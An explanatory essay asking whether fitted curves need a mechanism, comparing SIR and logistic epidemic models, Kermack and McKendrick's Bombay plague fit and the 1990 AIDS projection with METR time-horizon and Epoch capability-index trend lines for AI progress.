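# Do fitted curves of AI capability and risk need a mechanism? The comparison with epidemic models

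## Mechanistic models and descriptive curves, in epidemics and in AI evaluation

Fitting a curve means choosing a mathematical function and adjusting its constants until it matches a set of measurements as closely as possible. Epidemiologists fit curves to counts of cases and deaths. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence fit them to test results, plotting the ability of each new AI system against its release date. Both fields use the curves mainly to extrapolate beyond the measurements. It is an open question whether such a curve needs a mechanism, meaning an account of the process that produces the numbers.

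In an invented city of one million people, an outbreak grows by about 22% a day, from 10 infectious people on day 0 to about 4,000 on day 30. One modeller derives a curve from equations for how infectious people infect others. Another fits an exponential based only on the shape of the data. Both curves fit the first month equally well. By day 60, the exponential reaches 1.6 million infectious people, more than live in the city, while the curve derived from the equations never rises above about 153,000.

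Few people would hesitate over that choice. It is harder when the colleague's curve levels off in a believable way, and harder still when nobody can say what corresponds to the city's population, which is roughly the situation with AI. Someone still has to decide which curve to trust past the last data point, and whether being derived from a mechanism is a good reason to trust it.

### The susceptible-infected-removed model

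The lower curve comes from the susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model, the simplest case of a theory that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. SIR is a compartmental model, which means it divides a population into groups and gives the rates of movement between them. *S* is the number of people who can still catch the disease, *I* the number who have it and can pass it on, and *R* the number who have recovered with immunity or died. The three add up to the total population, *N*.

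$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N} \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The left-hand side of each equation is the daily change in the size of one group. The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per day. Here β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, which is the number of contacts per day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes the disease on. Some of those contacts are with people who have already had the disease, so the equations multiply β by S/N, the fraction still susceptible, and then by *I*, the number of infectious people. The term is negative in the equation for *S* and positive in the equation for *I* because every new infection moves one person from *S* to *I*. The other term, γI, is the number of people who stop being infectious each day. If a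 constant fraction γ of infectious people recover or die each day, the average infectious period is 1/γ days. The equations leave out births and unrelated deaths, which hardly matter over a few months.

The invented city has β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. A case there lasts five days on average and causes 0.4 infections a day while nearly everyone is susceptible, so it causes two in all. That number is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections caused by one case when everyone is susceptible:

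$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

Early on, S/N is close to 1, so the equation for *I* simplifies to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infectious people then grows exponentially at the rate β − γ, here 0.2 a day, and doubles about every three and a half days. The colleague drew this same curve, which is why the two curves agree for a month.

They diverge because *S*, the number of susceptible people, falls. The number of infectious people can grow only while βS/N is larger than γ, that is, while the susceptible fraction is above 1/R0. With an R0 of 2, growth stops once half the city has caught the disease, and the outbreak dies away after about 80% have. The peak follows from the assumptions that people catch the disease from each other and can catch it only once, so the modeller doesn't have to add it by hand.

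SIR is a mechanistic model in this sense. Its equations describe how the process works, so its constants stand for things that someone could measure separately. A doctor who records how long patients stay infectious can estimate 1/γ without looking at the epidemic curve.

### A curve chosen for its shape

The colleague has better options than an exponential. A common one for the running total of cases is the logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

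$$C(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *K* is the final total, *k* the steepness, and *t*₀ the day on which the total reaches half of *K*. Under this curve, new cases per day form a symmetrical bell, and some modellers fit a bell directly to daily counts. The formula has no term for contact, recovery or immunity. Used this way, it is a descriptive curve, a mathematical shape fitted to data with no claim about the process behind it. Epidemiologists also call such curves phenomenological or statistical.

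Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, used a logistic curve with five constants, which lets cases level off more slowly or quickly than they rose. The data were confirmed COVID-19 cases in 251 countries and regions up to 29 March 2020. Many regions had only a few weeks of counts, so Kriston assumed that the constants are similar across regions, which pulls each region's curve towards the average. The model does not include control measures.

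The same formula can be mechanistic or descriptive, depending on what the modeller claims its constants represent. Setting γ to zero in the SIR model removes recovery, and the number of infected people then follows a logistic curve exactly, with *K* equal to the population and *k* equal to β. A modeller who derives the curve this way has to accept the population as its ceiling, while one who chose it for its shape uses whatever value of *K* fits best.

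Most working models mix the two kinds, as Kriston points out, though one usually predominates. Modellers often keep the compartments of SIR but let the transmission rate β vary smoothly over time to fit the counts, without explaining why people's behaviour changed. Kriston's curve is mainly descriptive but slightly mechanistic, since its S-shape comes from the ecological idea that a growing population limits its own growth.

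### The two fits behind a time horizon

The best-known fitted curve in AI evaluation comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length describes how hard the task is, not how long the system works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully.

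Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all from software work, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, they used researchers' estimates instead. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

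What follows is two separate fits. One produces a success curve for each system, a logistic curve again but now with the logarithm of task length along the bottom instead of time:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task length, and *b* and *h* are fitted separately for each system. The constant *b* sets how sharply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other fit is a trend line, a straight line through the logarithm of each system's *h* plotted against its release date. A straight line on this plot means that *h* grows exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time.

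Invented numbers make the procedure easier to follow. Suppose that three systems, released a year apart, have these success rates:

| Human time for the task | System A, January 2024 | System B, January 2025 | System C, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67% | 89% | 97% |
| 20 minutes | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 80 minutes | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 320 minutes | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| **Horizon from the success curve** | **10 minutes** | **40 minutes** | **160 minutes** |

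No system in the table succeeded exactly half the time at any task length, so the horizon is taken from the point where the success curve crosses 50%. For System B, that point lies between 20 and 80 minutes, at 40. Because *b* is 1 in these numbers, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length. System B's odds on a 20-minute task are therefore 40 to 20, or two to one, which is a 67% chance of success. The trend line runs through horizons of 10, 40 and 160 minutes, quadrupling every year and so doubling every six months. Extended to January 2028, it gives a horizon of 2,560 minutes, which is about 43 hours, or roughly a working week.

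In the real data, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days across systems released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

A 50% horizon is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The success curve also depends on the debatable assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take.

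Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-ran the procedure on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They stress that release dates play no part in the success curves, so the horizons could have stayed flat or fallen. The exponential growth is therefore a striking finding about the data, but it comes without a mechanism, because neither fit has a term for computing power, training data or the number of researchers. In SIR terms, METR has measured the equivalent of the early growth rate, β − γ, but has no equivalent of β or γ to explain it.

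### Many tests on one scale

A capability index is a single score for an AI system, estimated from its results on many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index of Epoch AI, a research group. It gives every system a capability *C*, and every test a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumes that a system's score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A system whose capability equals a test's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 tests. The method can compare systems that never took the same test, as long as other systems' scores link their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty, for example, changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by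 giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. As with time horizons, the fit does not use release dates. Ho and colleagues plotted the leading systems by release date afterwards and found a roughly straight line that rises 0.55 units a year. The index covers far more kinds of test than the time horizon does, but as Nguyen and Fithian note, it is harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), but it is hard to say what a lead of one unit means in practice.

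### Four tasks for a fitted curve

Kriston writes that epidemiologists usually use mechanistic models to compare scenarios and estimate the effects of interventions, and descriptive curves to forecast. That division is a reasonable start, but "forecast" is too broad. People may use a fitted curve to summarise data, to forecast a short way ahead, to forecast far ahead, or to predict the effect of an action. Evidence that a curve does one of these well is weak evidence that it does the others well.

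A summary covers only the dates that have data. "Horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025" is a summary, and a straight line can provide it without a mechanism. It can still mislead if the measurements shift. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of systems mostly overlapped. METR attributed the change to a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks.

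Forecasting a short way ahead also assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue a little longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a possible speed-up. In February METR added an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published a later update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that update that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the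 task suite had changed again and most of its human times were estimates, but the long-run trend seems to have underpredicted horizons by a factor of about two in under a year.

A long-range forecast from a fitted curve assumes that the underlying process will not change, or that the curve already allows for the change. What counts as long-range depends on the process, and for COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, two months was long-range. Kriston's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 2.5 after two weeks, 4 after one month and 7 after two months, and the two-month figure for Bangladesh was too low by a factor of more than 400. Kriston traced the worst errors to regions whose control measures had worked much better or much worse than average. In AI, the forecast range is easier to measure in doublings. Cotra's trend forecast covered fewer than two. Kwa and colleagues extended their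 line to tasks of one working month (167 hours), about six and a half doublings beyond o3, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They cautioned that the trend could change before then. Ho and colleagues, whose extrapolation reaches a capability of 4.4 in October 2028, similarly warned that it takes no account of what drives the trend. The choice of curve also begins to matter at this range. METR fits an exponential rather than a logistic curve because it has seen no slowing, and because a logistic curve fitted only to its early rise can level off almost anywhere.

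Predicting the effect of an intervention is a different kind of task. Suppose the invented city cuts contacts by a quarter. In SIR, β falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while γ stays at 0.2, so the early growth rate halves from 0.2 to 0.1 and the doubling time rises from three and a half days to seven. Someone with only the fitted exponential could not have worked this out, and might well have guessed that growth would slow by a quarter. The SIR prediction depends on the equations being right, and it will be wrong if infection does not rise in proportion to contacts.

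A descriptive curve can even mislead readers about whether control measures were needed. Kriston worried that readers would see fairly accurate forecasts from a model with no control measures in it and conclude that the measures had been unnecessary. Kriston argued that the forecasts were more likely accurate because most regions took similar measures at similar times, so the average curve already reflected their effect.

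Nguyen and Fithian write that the time-horizon plot helped to catalyse advocacy for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The case for acting may need only a forecast of what will happen if nobody does. But METR's trend line can't be used to estimate how much a limit on computing power would lengthen the doubling time, because its only input is the date and none of its constants represents computing power.

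## What Kermack and McKendrick claimed for their fitted curve

People were fitting curves to epidemics long before the SIR model. William Farr, who analysed deaths for the Registrar General of England and Wales, proposed a "law of epidemics" in 1840. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* places this law at the start of a long line of models in which daily cases follow a bell curve. In 1866, while the cattle disease rinderpest was still spreading, Farr compared the cases in successive four-week periods. Cases were rising, but by a smaller factor each period, so he predicted in a letter that the epidemic would soon end. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* describes this as probably the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic.

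Suppose that 100 cattle fall ill in one period, then 400, 800, 800, 400 and 100 in the periods that follow. The ratio of each count to the one before starts at 4 and halves each time, so someone who knows the rule can work out the rest from the first three counts. The second difference of the logarithms is constant. Counts that obey the rule exactly lie on the normal curve of statistics, but the rule doesn't explain why the ratio falls.

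In papers published between 1905 and 1907, John Brownlee, a physician at Glasgow's fever hospitals with a degree in mathematics, fitted epidemics with the statistician Karl Pearson's family of curves and connected their near-symmetry with Farr's rule (Farewell and Johnson, 2013, *Dr John Brownlee*). He later argued that only a decline in the organism's infectivity could reasonably produce this pattern. The argument has some appeal, because if the organism weakens as the epidemic goes on, each case infects fewer others and the growth ratio falls, as Farr's rule requires.

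Ronald Ross, who had shown that mosquitoes transmit malaria, preferred to work in the opposite direction. *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012) quotes the distinction he drew in 1916. In the first method, "we commence with observed statistics, endeavour to fit analytical laws to them", and work backwards to the cause. In the second, "we assume a knowledge of the causes", write differential equations on that assumption, work out the consequences and compare them with the statistics. Ross called the first method *a posteriori* and the second *a priori*, but Brownlee used the labels the other way round, so they are best avoided. Ross thought that epidemics were complicated enough to need both methods.

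Ross and Brownlee's disagreement shows how inferring a cause from the shape of a curve can go wrong. In Ross's equations, the number of susceptible people fell and the organism did not change. Yet Ross pointed out that they too gave almost perfectly symmetrical curves when an epidemic was short and sharp, like those Brownlee had studied. A symmetrical curve therefore did not favour Brownlee's explanation over Ross's. According to Farewell and Johnson, Brownlee conceded in 1915 that he might have misread one of Ross's equations, but still expected other hypotheses to play a large part, perhaps the largest. Ross doubted that an organism could raise and lower its own infectivity, but would not contest Brownlee's results until someone had tried fitting the new curves to known epidemics.

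### From three equations to a bell curve

About a decade later, Kermack and McKendrick, two researchers in Edinburgh, made an attempt of that kind. McKendrick had been with Ross in Sierra Leone, and *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927) took up the problem that Ross and the mathematician Hilda Hudson had worked on. Kermack and McKendrick wanted to know why epidemics end. The two common explanations were that no susceptible people remain, or that the organism has lost its virulence, which is close to what Brownlee believed. They showed that an epidemic can end while many people are still susceptible and the organism is as infectious as ever, so neither explanation follows from the fact that an epidemic has ended.

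Their general theory lets a patient's infectivity, and chances of recovery and death, vary from day to day during the illness. The SIR equations are the special case in which these rates are constant. Kermack and McKendrick used their own letters for them, which are convenient here because they keep the number of people removed apart from the reproduction number R0:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\kappa xy \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \kappa xy - ly \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = ly$$

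The susceptible are *x*, the infected *y* and the removed *z*. The constant κ is β/N in the earlier notation, and *l* is γ. Dividing the equation for *x* by the equation for *z* eliminates both *y* and time, and leaves dx/dz = −(κ/l)x. Each removal, in other words, goes with the loss of a fixed fraction of the people who are still susceptible. It follows that *x* falls exponentially as *z* grows, from its starting value *x*₀:

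$$x = x_0 e^{-\kappa z / l}$$

Since the three groups add up to *N*, the number infected is N − x − z. Putting that into the equation for *z* gives an equation with only one unknown:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = l\left(N - x_0 e^{-\kappa z / l} - z\right)$$

This is as far as exact algebra goes, because no explicit formula gives *z* in terms of *t*. A modern reader would hand the equation to a computer. Kermack and McKendrick replaced the exponential with the first three terms of its series, using e^(−u) ≈ 1 − u + u²/2. The replacement is accurate only if κz/l stays small, which means that the epidemic must infect only a modest share of the susceptible population. With *y*₀ for the number infected at the start and R0, in today's notation, for κx₀/l, the equation becomes:

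$$\frac{dz}{dt} \approx l\left[\,y_0 + (R_0 - 1)z - \frac{R_0^2}{2x_0}z^2\right]$$

Kermack and McKendrick assumed that κz/l is small but kept the term in z², because the term in z is also small when R0 is close to 1, and so the squared term still matters. It is also the only term that can stop removals from rising exponentially for ever.

This version does have an explicit solution, and the rate of removal comes out as a bell curve. Kermack and McKendrick compared it with weekly deaths from plague on the island of Bombay between 17 December 1905 and 21 July 1906. At least 80 to 90% of the reported cases were fatal, so they took deaths as roughly equal to removals. Their curve for deaths per week, with *t* in weeks, was:

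$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 890\,\operatorname{sech}^2(0.2t - 3.4)$$

The function sech *u*, the hyperbolic secant, is 2/(e^u + e^(−u)). It equals 1 when *u* is zero and falls symmetrically on either side. The curve therefore rises from about four deaths a week to a peak of 890 in week 17, around the middle of April, then falls to about 20 by week 30. According to *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, Kermack and McKendrick chose the three numbers by eye to give a good fit, because fitting the full equations was beyond the computing methods of the time.

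The Bombay curve is the slope of a logistic curve, which is often used to describe data without explaining it. If the running total of deaths follows a logistic curve with a final total of 8,900, a steepness of 0.4 a week and a midpoint in week 17, then the weekly deaths are exactly 890 sech²(0.2t − 3.4). Anyone could have got the same curve by fitting a logistic to the totals, without assuming anything about susceptible people. Kermack and McKendrick's derivation gave them an interpretation of the curve, but the fit was not evidence for that interpretation over a purely descriptive use of the same curve.

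The theory does make one prediction about shape that can't be tested with deaths alone. In a small epidemic the curve of removals is symmetrical, but the curve of new infections is not. New infections per week are κxy, and since the number of susceptible people, *x*, falls throughout, new infections peak before the number of sick people, *y*, does. A record of the dates on which people caught the disease might have shown this, but the Bombay figures recorded only deaths.

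### Five assumptions and a warning

Plague is mainly a disease of rats, and fleas carry it. Kermack and McKendrick assumed that plague in people reflected plague in rats, and set out what else the curve took for granted:

1. All uninfected rats were equally susceptible.
2. Every susceptible rat on the island had the same chance of catching plague.
3. A rat's infectivity, and its chances of recovery and death, stayed the same throughout its illness.
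4. Every rat that caught plague either died or became immune.
5. Fleas were so numerous that the disease spread as if rats infected one another by contact.

Kermack and McKendrick had worked out separately why the fifth assumption would help. When a disease needs an intermediate host, an epidemic depends on the product of the two population densities, and its size depends on how plentiful the intermediate host is. There is no epidemic if fleas are very scarce, but if they are very numerous the result is the same as for a disease that spreads by contact, so the simpler equations are enough. They did not show that Bombay had that many fleas.

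Kermack and McKendrick wrote that none of the five assumptions was strictly true. They called the formula a very rough approximation, told readers not to expect a close fit to the data, and warned that "deductions as to the actual values of the various constants should not be drawn". Their only positive claim was that the curve, which implies constant rates throughout the epidemic, roughly matches the observed figures.

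Kermack and McKendrick followed their own warning: they gave the three numbers in the curve's formula but never converted them into an infectious period, an infection rate or a number of susceptible rats or people. They said this was because the assumptions were false. They did not say that these constants looked unrealistic, and since they never printed them, a reader in 1927 had no values to judge.

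Kermack and McKendrick had no objection in principle to estimating rates from data, since elsewhere in the paper they gave a method for recovering how infectivity and the chance of removal change over the course of an illness. But the method needs records over time of how many people are susceptible, ill and removed. They noted that this information may be incomplete in particular cases, and for Bombay they had only weekly deaths.

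### The threshold result

The paper's main finding is that infections can grow only while enough people are still susceptible, as in the invented city. Kermack and McKendrick expressed this limit as a threshold density, l/κ. If the population density is below it from the start, no epidemic can occur. This result does not depend on the Bombay data.

They also calculated how large an epidemic will be. If the starting density is slightly above the threshold, by *n* people per unit of area, about 2*n* people per unit of area will catch the disease. For example, if the threshold is 1,000 people per square kilometre and a town has 1,050, an epidemic will infect about 100 people per square kilometre and leave about 950 susceptible. The density of susceptible people ends about as far below the threshold as it began above it, because people who are already ill when the epidemic stops growing go on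 infecting others.

A threshold that held only for constant rates would be of limited interest, because nobody is equally infectious on every day of an illness. Kermack and McKendrick therefore proved it for any pattern of infectivity and removal. Let *p* be the proportion of the population that catches the disease, and let *A* be the total infectivity of one case, added up over the whole illness and allowing for the chance that the patient has already recovered or died. If the few initial cases are ignored:

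$$-\ln(1 - p) = A N p$$

The left-hand side measures how much infection people must have been exposed to for only a fraction 1 − *p* to escape. The right-hand side measures the infection that *Np* cases produce. For any *p* above zero, −ln(1 − *p*) is larger than *p*, so the equation can hold only if *AN* is greater than 1. That is the threshold, and *AN* is what epidemiologists now call R0. Some people always escape, because the left-hand side would be infinite if *p* were 1.

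This argument doesn't require fitting any constants. Its main assumptions are that everyone is equally susceptible, that the population mixes evenly and that one attack gives complete immunity. Under those assumptions, a threshold exists even if nobody knows its value. In a population exactly at its threshold, a 5% rise in infectivity causes an epidemic that reaches about 10% of people, where before there would have been none. Kermack and McKendrick suggested that such small changes might account for some of the large epidemics that seem to have no obvious cause. They also warned that in a growing population, the longer an epidemic is delayed, the worse it will be.

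Farr's rule could not have produced any of this, because it has no term for population. The threshold result is a good argument for building mechanistic models to understand epidemics, but that argument would hold even if the Bombay curve had fitted badly.

### Bacaër's reanalysis

Bacaër (2012), in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, calls the Bombay chart the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology. Kermack and McKendrick had avoided working out what the constants would have to be. Bacaër did so and found that holding the rates constant leads to quite unrealistic values.

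Three numbers define the curve, but the model has four unknowns: the number of people susceptible at the start, the number infected at the start, the infection rate and the removal rate. Different combinations of values can therefore fit it. The curve starts at about four deaths a week, which could come from one infected person with a short illness or from three people whose illnesses last about three times as long. The early growth rate of 0.4 a week fixes only the product of R0 − 1 and the removal rate, so a longer illness requires a higher R0. With a higher R0, the epidemic infects a larger share of the people at risk. Because the total number of deaths is fixed at about 8,900, there must then be fewer people at risk.

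To get any values at all, someone has to choose one of the unknowns. Working back from the 1927 curve with the SIR equations gives these values for one, two and three initial cases:

| Infected at the start | Susceptible at the start | Infectious period | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 57,000 | 1.6 days | 1.09 |
| 2 | about 35,000 | 3.0 days | 1.17 |
| 3 | about 28,000 | 4.3 days | 1.24 |

All three rows give a peak of roughly 900 deaths a week when put back into the full SIR equations. (The approximate formulas from 1927 give slightly different values, such as an R0 of 1.10 for one initial case, because they are accurate only when R0 is very close to 1.) Assuming three initial cases instead of one nearly triples the infectious period and halves the number of people at risk, and we can't tell from the deaths which row is right.

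Bombay had about a million inhabitants. If the model is right, only 3% to 6% of them could catch plague. Fixing the susceptible population at a million and solving for the initial cases gives even less plausible results. With 8,900 deaths, the epidemic would have ended after infecting less than 1% of the city. R0 must have been about 1.0045 for so small a loss of susceptible people to stop it. Deaths grew by about 49% a week early on, and an R0 that close to 1 can produce such growth only if each infection lasts less than two hours. The number of people infected at the start would be about 0.04.

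This comparison is a plausibility check, which tests a fitted constant against evidence from outside the fit. Here that evidence is the size of the city and the fact that infected people come in whole numbers. The check shows that something is wrong with the model, but it doesn't identify the fault. If only a few crowded districts were exposed, 57,000 people at risk might not be absurd. Kermack and McKendrick could also have replied that their assumptions were about rats. If each human death stood for an unknown number of rat deaths, the figures in the table would not describe people, and the contradiction would disappear. But that number would be a fifth unknown, which would make the model's constants even harder to determine.

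Bacaër found stronger evidence in reports published at the time. Plague returned to Bombay every year from 1897 until at least 1911, with a marked seasonal pattern. Bacaër concluded that the 1906 epidemic ended because of the season, and is a poor example of an epidemic that stops because the number of susceptible people falls below a threshold.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the 1906 figures, but they lead to different expectations for 1907. In the middle row of the table, about 25,000 people are still susceptible when the epidemic ends, some 4,500 below the threshold. New cases could not start another epidemic until births or migration had made up that shortfall, and a repeat on the same scale would need nearly 10,000 new susceptible people. If the season was responsible, we would expect plague back the next year even without them. Recurrence alone doesn't settle the question,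 because rats breed quickly and a steady supply of new susceptible animals might also bring plague back. But fifteen years of outbreaks at the same time of year would be a strange coincidence if the season had no effect.

Kermack and McKendrick's curve assumes that rates stayed constant from December to July, which turned out to be false. This assumption is not among the five they listed, the third of which was that rates stay constant during each rat's illness. It appears only in their closing remark, as something the curve implies and the figures roughly support. They were careful there to write only that the curve conformed to the data. Bacaër's work shows that even this was weak evidence, since a curve with constant rates fitted well in a city where the rates were changing with the season.

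This should not count in favor of curves without mechanisms. Farr's method would also have fitted the 1906 deaths, but it would have given no information about 1907. Bacaër replaced the model with another mechanistic one that includes both rats and fleas and lets the rates vary over the year. The evidence against the original explanation came from outside the fitted data, and most of it was already in print when Kermack and McKendrick drew their curve.

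### Epidemics in cages

Kermack and McKendrick continued the series for more than a decade. The MacTutor history of mathematics archive reprints extracts from the later papers on its page *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. The second paper, from 1932, adds a steady supply of new susceptible individuals and allows partial immunity. Kermack and McKendrick said they wanted to interpret disease in human communities, where people are born and migrate, and also experiments by the bacteriologist William Topley and others, who added fresh animals at a constant rate to cages where the disease was already present. The third paper, from 1933, adds deaths from other causes, at different rates for never-infected, sick and recovered animals.

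These additions prepared the theory for use on real measurements. *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics IV* analyses experimental epidemics of ectromelia, a viral disease of mice, and the fifth paper does the same for mouse typhoid, a bacterial disease that leaves incomplete immunity. The fourth paper's equations give the probability that a mouse will be alive and uninfected, infected or recovered on any day after it enters the cage. The analysis also has to allow for deaths from unrelated causes. Because most of the mice were young and of similar age when they arrived, Kermack and McKendrick could treat this background risk as depending only on time spent in the cage.

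The experimenters decided how many mice entered the cages and when, whereas nobody knew how many rats lived on the island of Bombay, how many were susceptible or how many new ones appeared each week. Kermack and McKendrick also no longer had to assume complete immunity, which they had listed among their untrue assumptions in 1927, and they now treated deaths from the disease separately from other deaths. Their choice of material suggests they thought a fit's constants could mean something only if the population's size and history were known and the equations' assumptions were at least approximately true of that population. They never stated this as a general rule.

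Kermack and McKendrick published their 1927 curve while stating that none of its assumptions strictly held. They did not think this made the curve worthless, but they ruled out treating a rough fit as a measurement of the constants. The stricter test, under which unrealistic constants count against the model itself, comes from later readers such as Bacaër, so it would be wrong to cite the 1927 paper as an early demand for biological plausibility. It may well be a good test, but it needs a defence that doesn't rely on that paper.

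Kermack and McKendrick's warning has little bearing on METR's trend line, because nobody claims that the line's slope measures a separate property of the process behind it. The warning applies more directly to a model of AI progress with terms for computing power or research effort, if its makers fit those terms to a single series of scores and then report the fitted values as facts about how AI research works.

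## The case for requiring a mechanism

Data support a fitted curve only under the conditions in which they were collected. Anyone who extends the curve assumes either that those conditions will last or that they know how a change in conditions would affect the result, which means having a mechanism, at least in outline. This is the strongest reason for the view that nobody should extend a curve beyond its data without a mechanism. Three arguments follow from it, about turning points, the effects of actions, and outside checks.

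Many curves fit a rising series equally well but imply different turning points, so the series alone can't show where the rise will end. Nor can a falling series alone show why it is falling. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020), in *Wrong but Useful*, point out that in mechanistic models an epidemic can die away either because too few susceptible people remain or because something, such as people keeping apart, has slowed transmission. Suppose the invented city cuts contacts by 60% on day 30, when about 4,000 people are infectious. β falls from 0.4 to 0.16, below γ, and the number of infectious people starts to shrink by about 4% a day. Even if the city kept this up until the disease had almost gone, more than 97% of its people would still be susceptible, and infections would grow again at nearly the old rate once contacts returned to normal. If the city had done nothing, infections would also have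 fallen eventually, but only after most people had caught the disease, and they could not have surged again soon. A curve fitted to the decline has no term that distinguishes these two situations.

One argument for requiring a mechanism is that a model can predict the effect of a new policy only if one of its terms represents what the policy changes. Holmdahl and Buckee, who work on disease dynamics at Harvard, use this argument to decide which kind of model suits which question. They think statistical forecasting models suit short-term questions, such as how many beds a hospital will need, and note that several of these models forecast only one week or a few weeks ahead. For the timing of a peak, the chance of a resurgence or the effect of an intervention, they recommend mechanistic models, because a modeller can change the assumptions about contact or immunity and run the model again. For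 example, they cite a study in which Stephen Kissler and colleagues examined whether COVID-19 would return every winter if immunity to it faded as immunity to milder coronaviruses does, a question that no curve fitted to the spring of 2020 could have addressed.

When a constant stands for something in the world, people can check it against outside knowledge. One version of the Bombay fit implies that patients stay infectious for two hours, and a doctor can say that's wrong without waiting for the forecast to fail. Nobody can check the steepness of a bell curve this way.

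### The 1990 projection of AIDS cases

On 16 March 1990, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a forecast that the AIDS epidemic in the United States had already peaked. Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California had applied Farr's law to the annual counts of new cases, which rose from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) gives their figures for new cases: 21,978 in 1988, 21,604 in 1989, 18,363 in 1990 and 921 in 1995, where the curve ends. Bregman and Langmuir estimated that the epidemic would total about 200,000 cases.

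Each of these numbers is calculated from the one before, without reference to HIV. Under Farr's law, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's is multiplied by the same factor every year. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) gives this factor as 0.8647. The 1988 figure is 1.137 times the 1987 figure. Multiplying 1.137 by 0.8647 gives 0.983, so the 1989 figure is slightly lower than the 1988 one. The next ratio is 0.850, and by 1995 it is 0.41.

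Unusually, the journal printed the paper with two critical editorials by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Cancer Institute. Its editor said that three expert reviewers had urged publication and that "only time will tell".

Reported AIDS cases passed the projected total in less than two years. CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* counts 206,392 by the end of 1991. Carrying the calculation forward gives about 84,000 new cases from 1988 to 1992, but CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* (1995) records 203,217. A wider definition of AIDS, which CDC adopted in late 1987 just as the fitted data ended, may explain part of the gap, but it can hardly explain why diagnoses rose when the projection had them falling. According to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, annual diagnoses peaked at 75,460 in 1992, when the projection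 put them at about 8,600. They fell sharply only after combination drug therapy arrived in late 1995.

Critics had good evidence against the projection as soon as it appeared. Nishiura reports that they cited a late-1980s survey estimating that about five times as many Americans were infected with HIV as the projected total of AIDS cases. The projection could be right only if four out of five infected people never developed AIDS, and doctors had no reason to expect that from what they knew about the disease. HIV usually takes years to cause AIDS. Under the incubation curve that forecasters in Japan used, about 19% of the people infected in a given year fall ill within five years and about 63% within ten. Most people who developed AIDS in the early 1990s would therefore already have had the virus in 1987.

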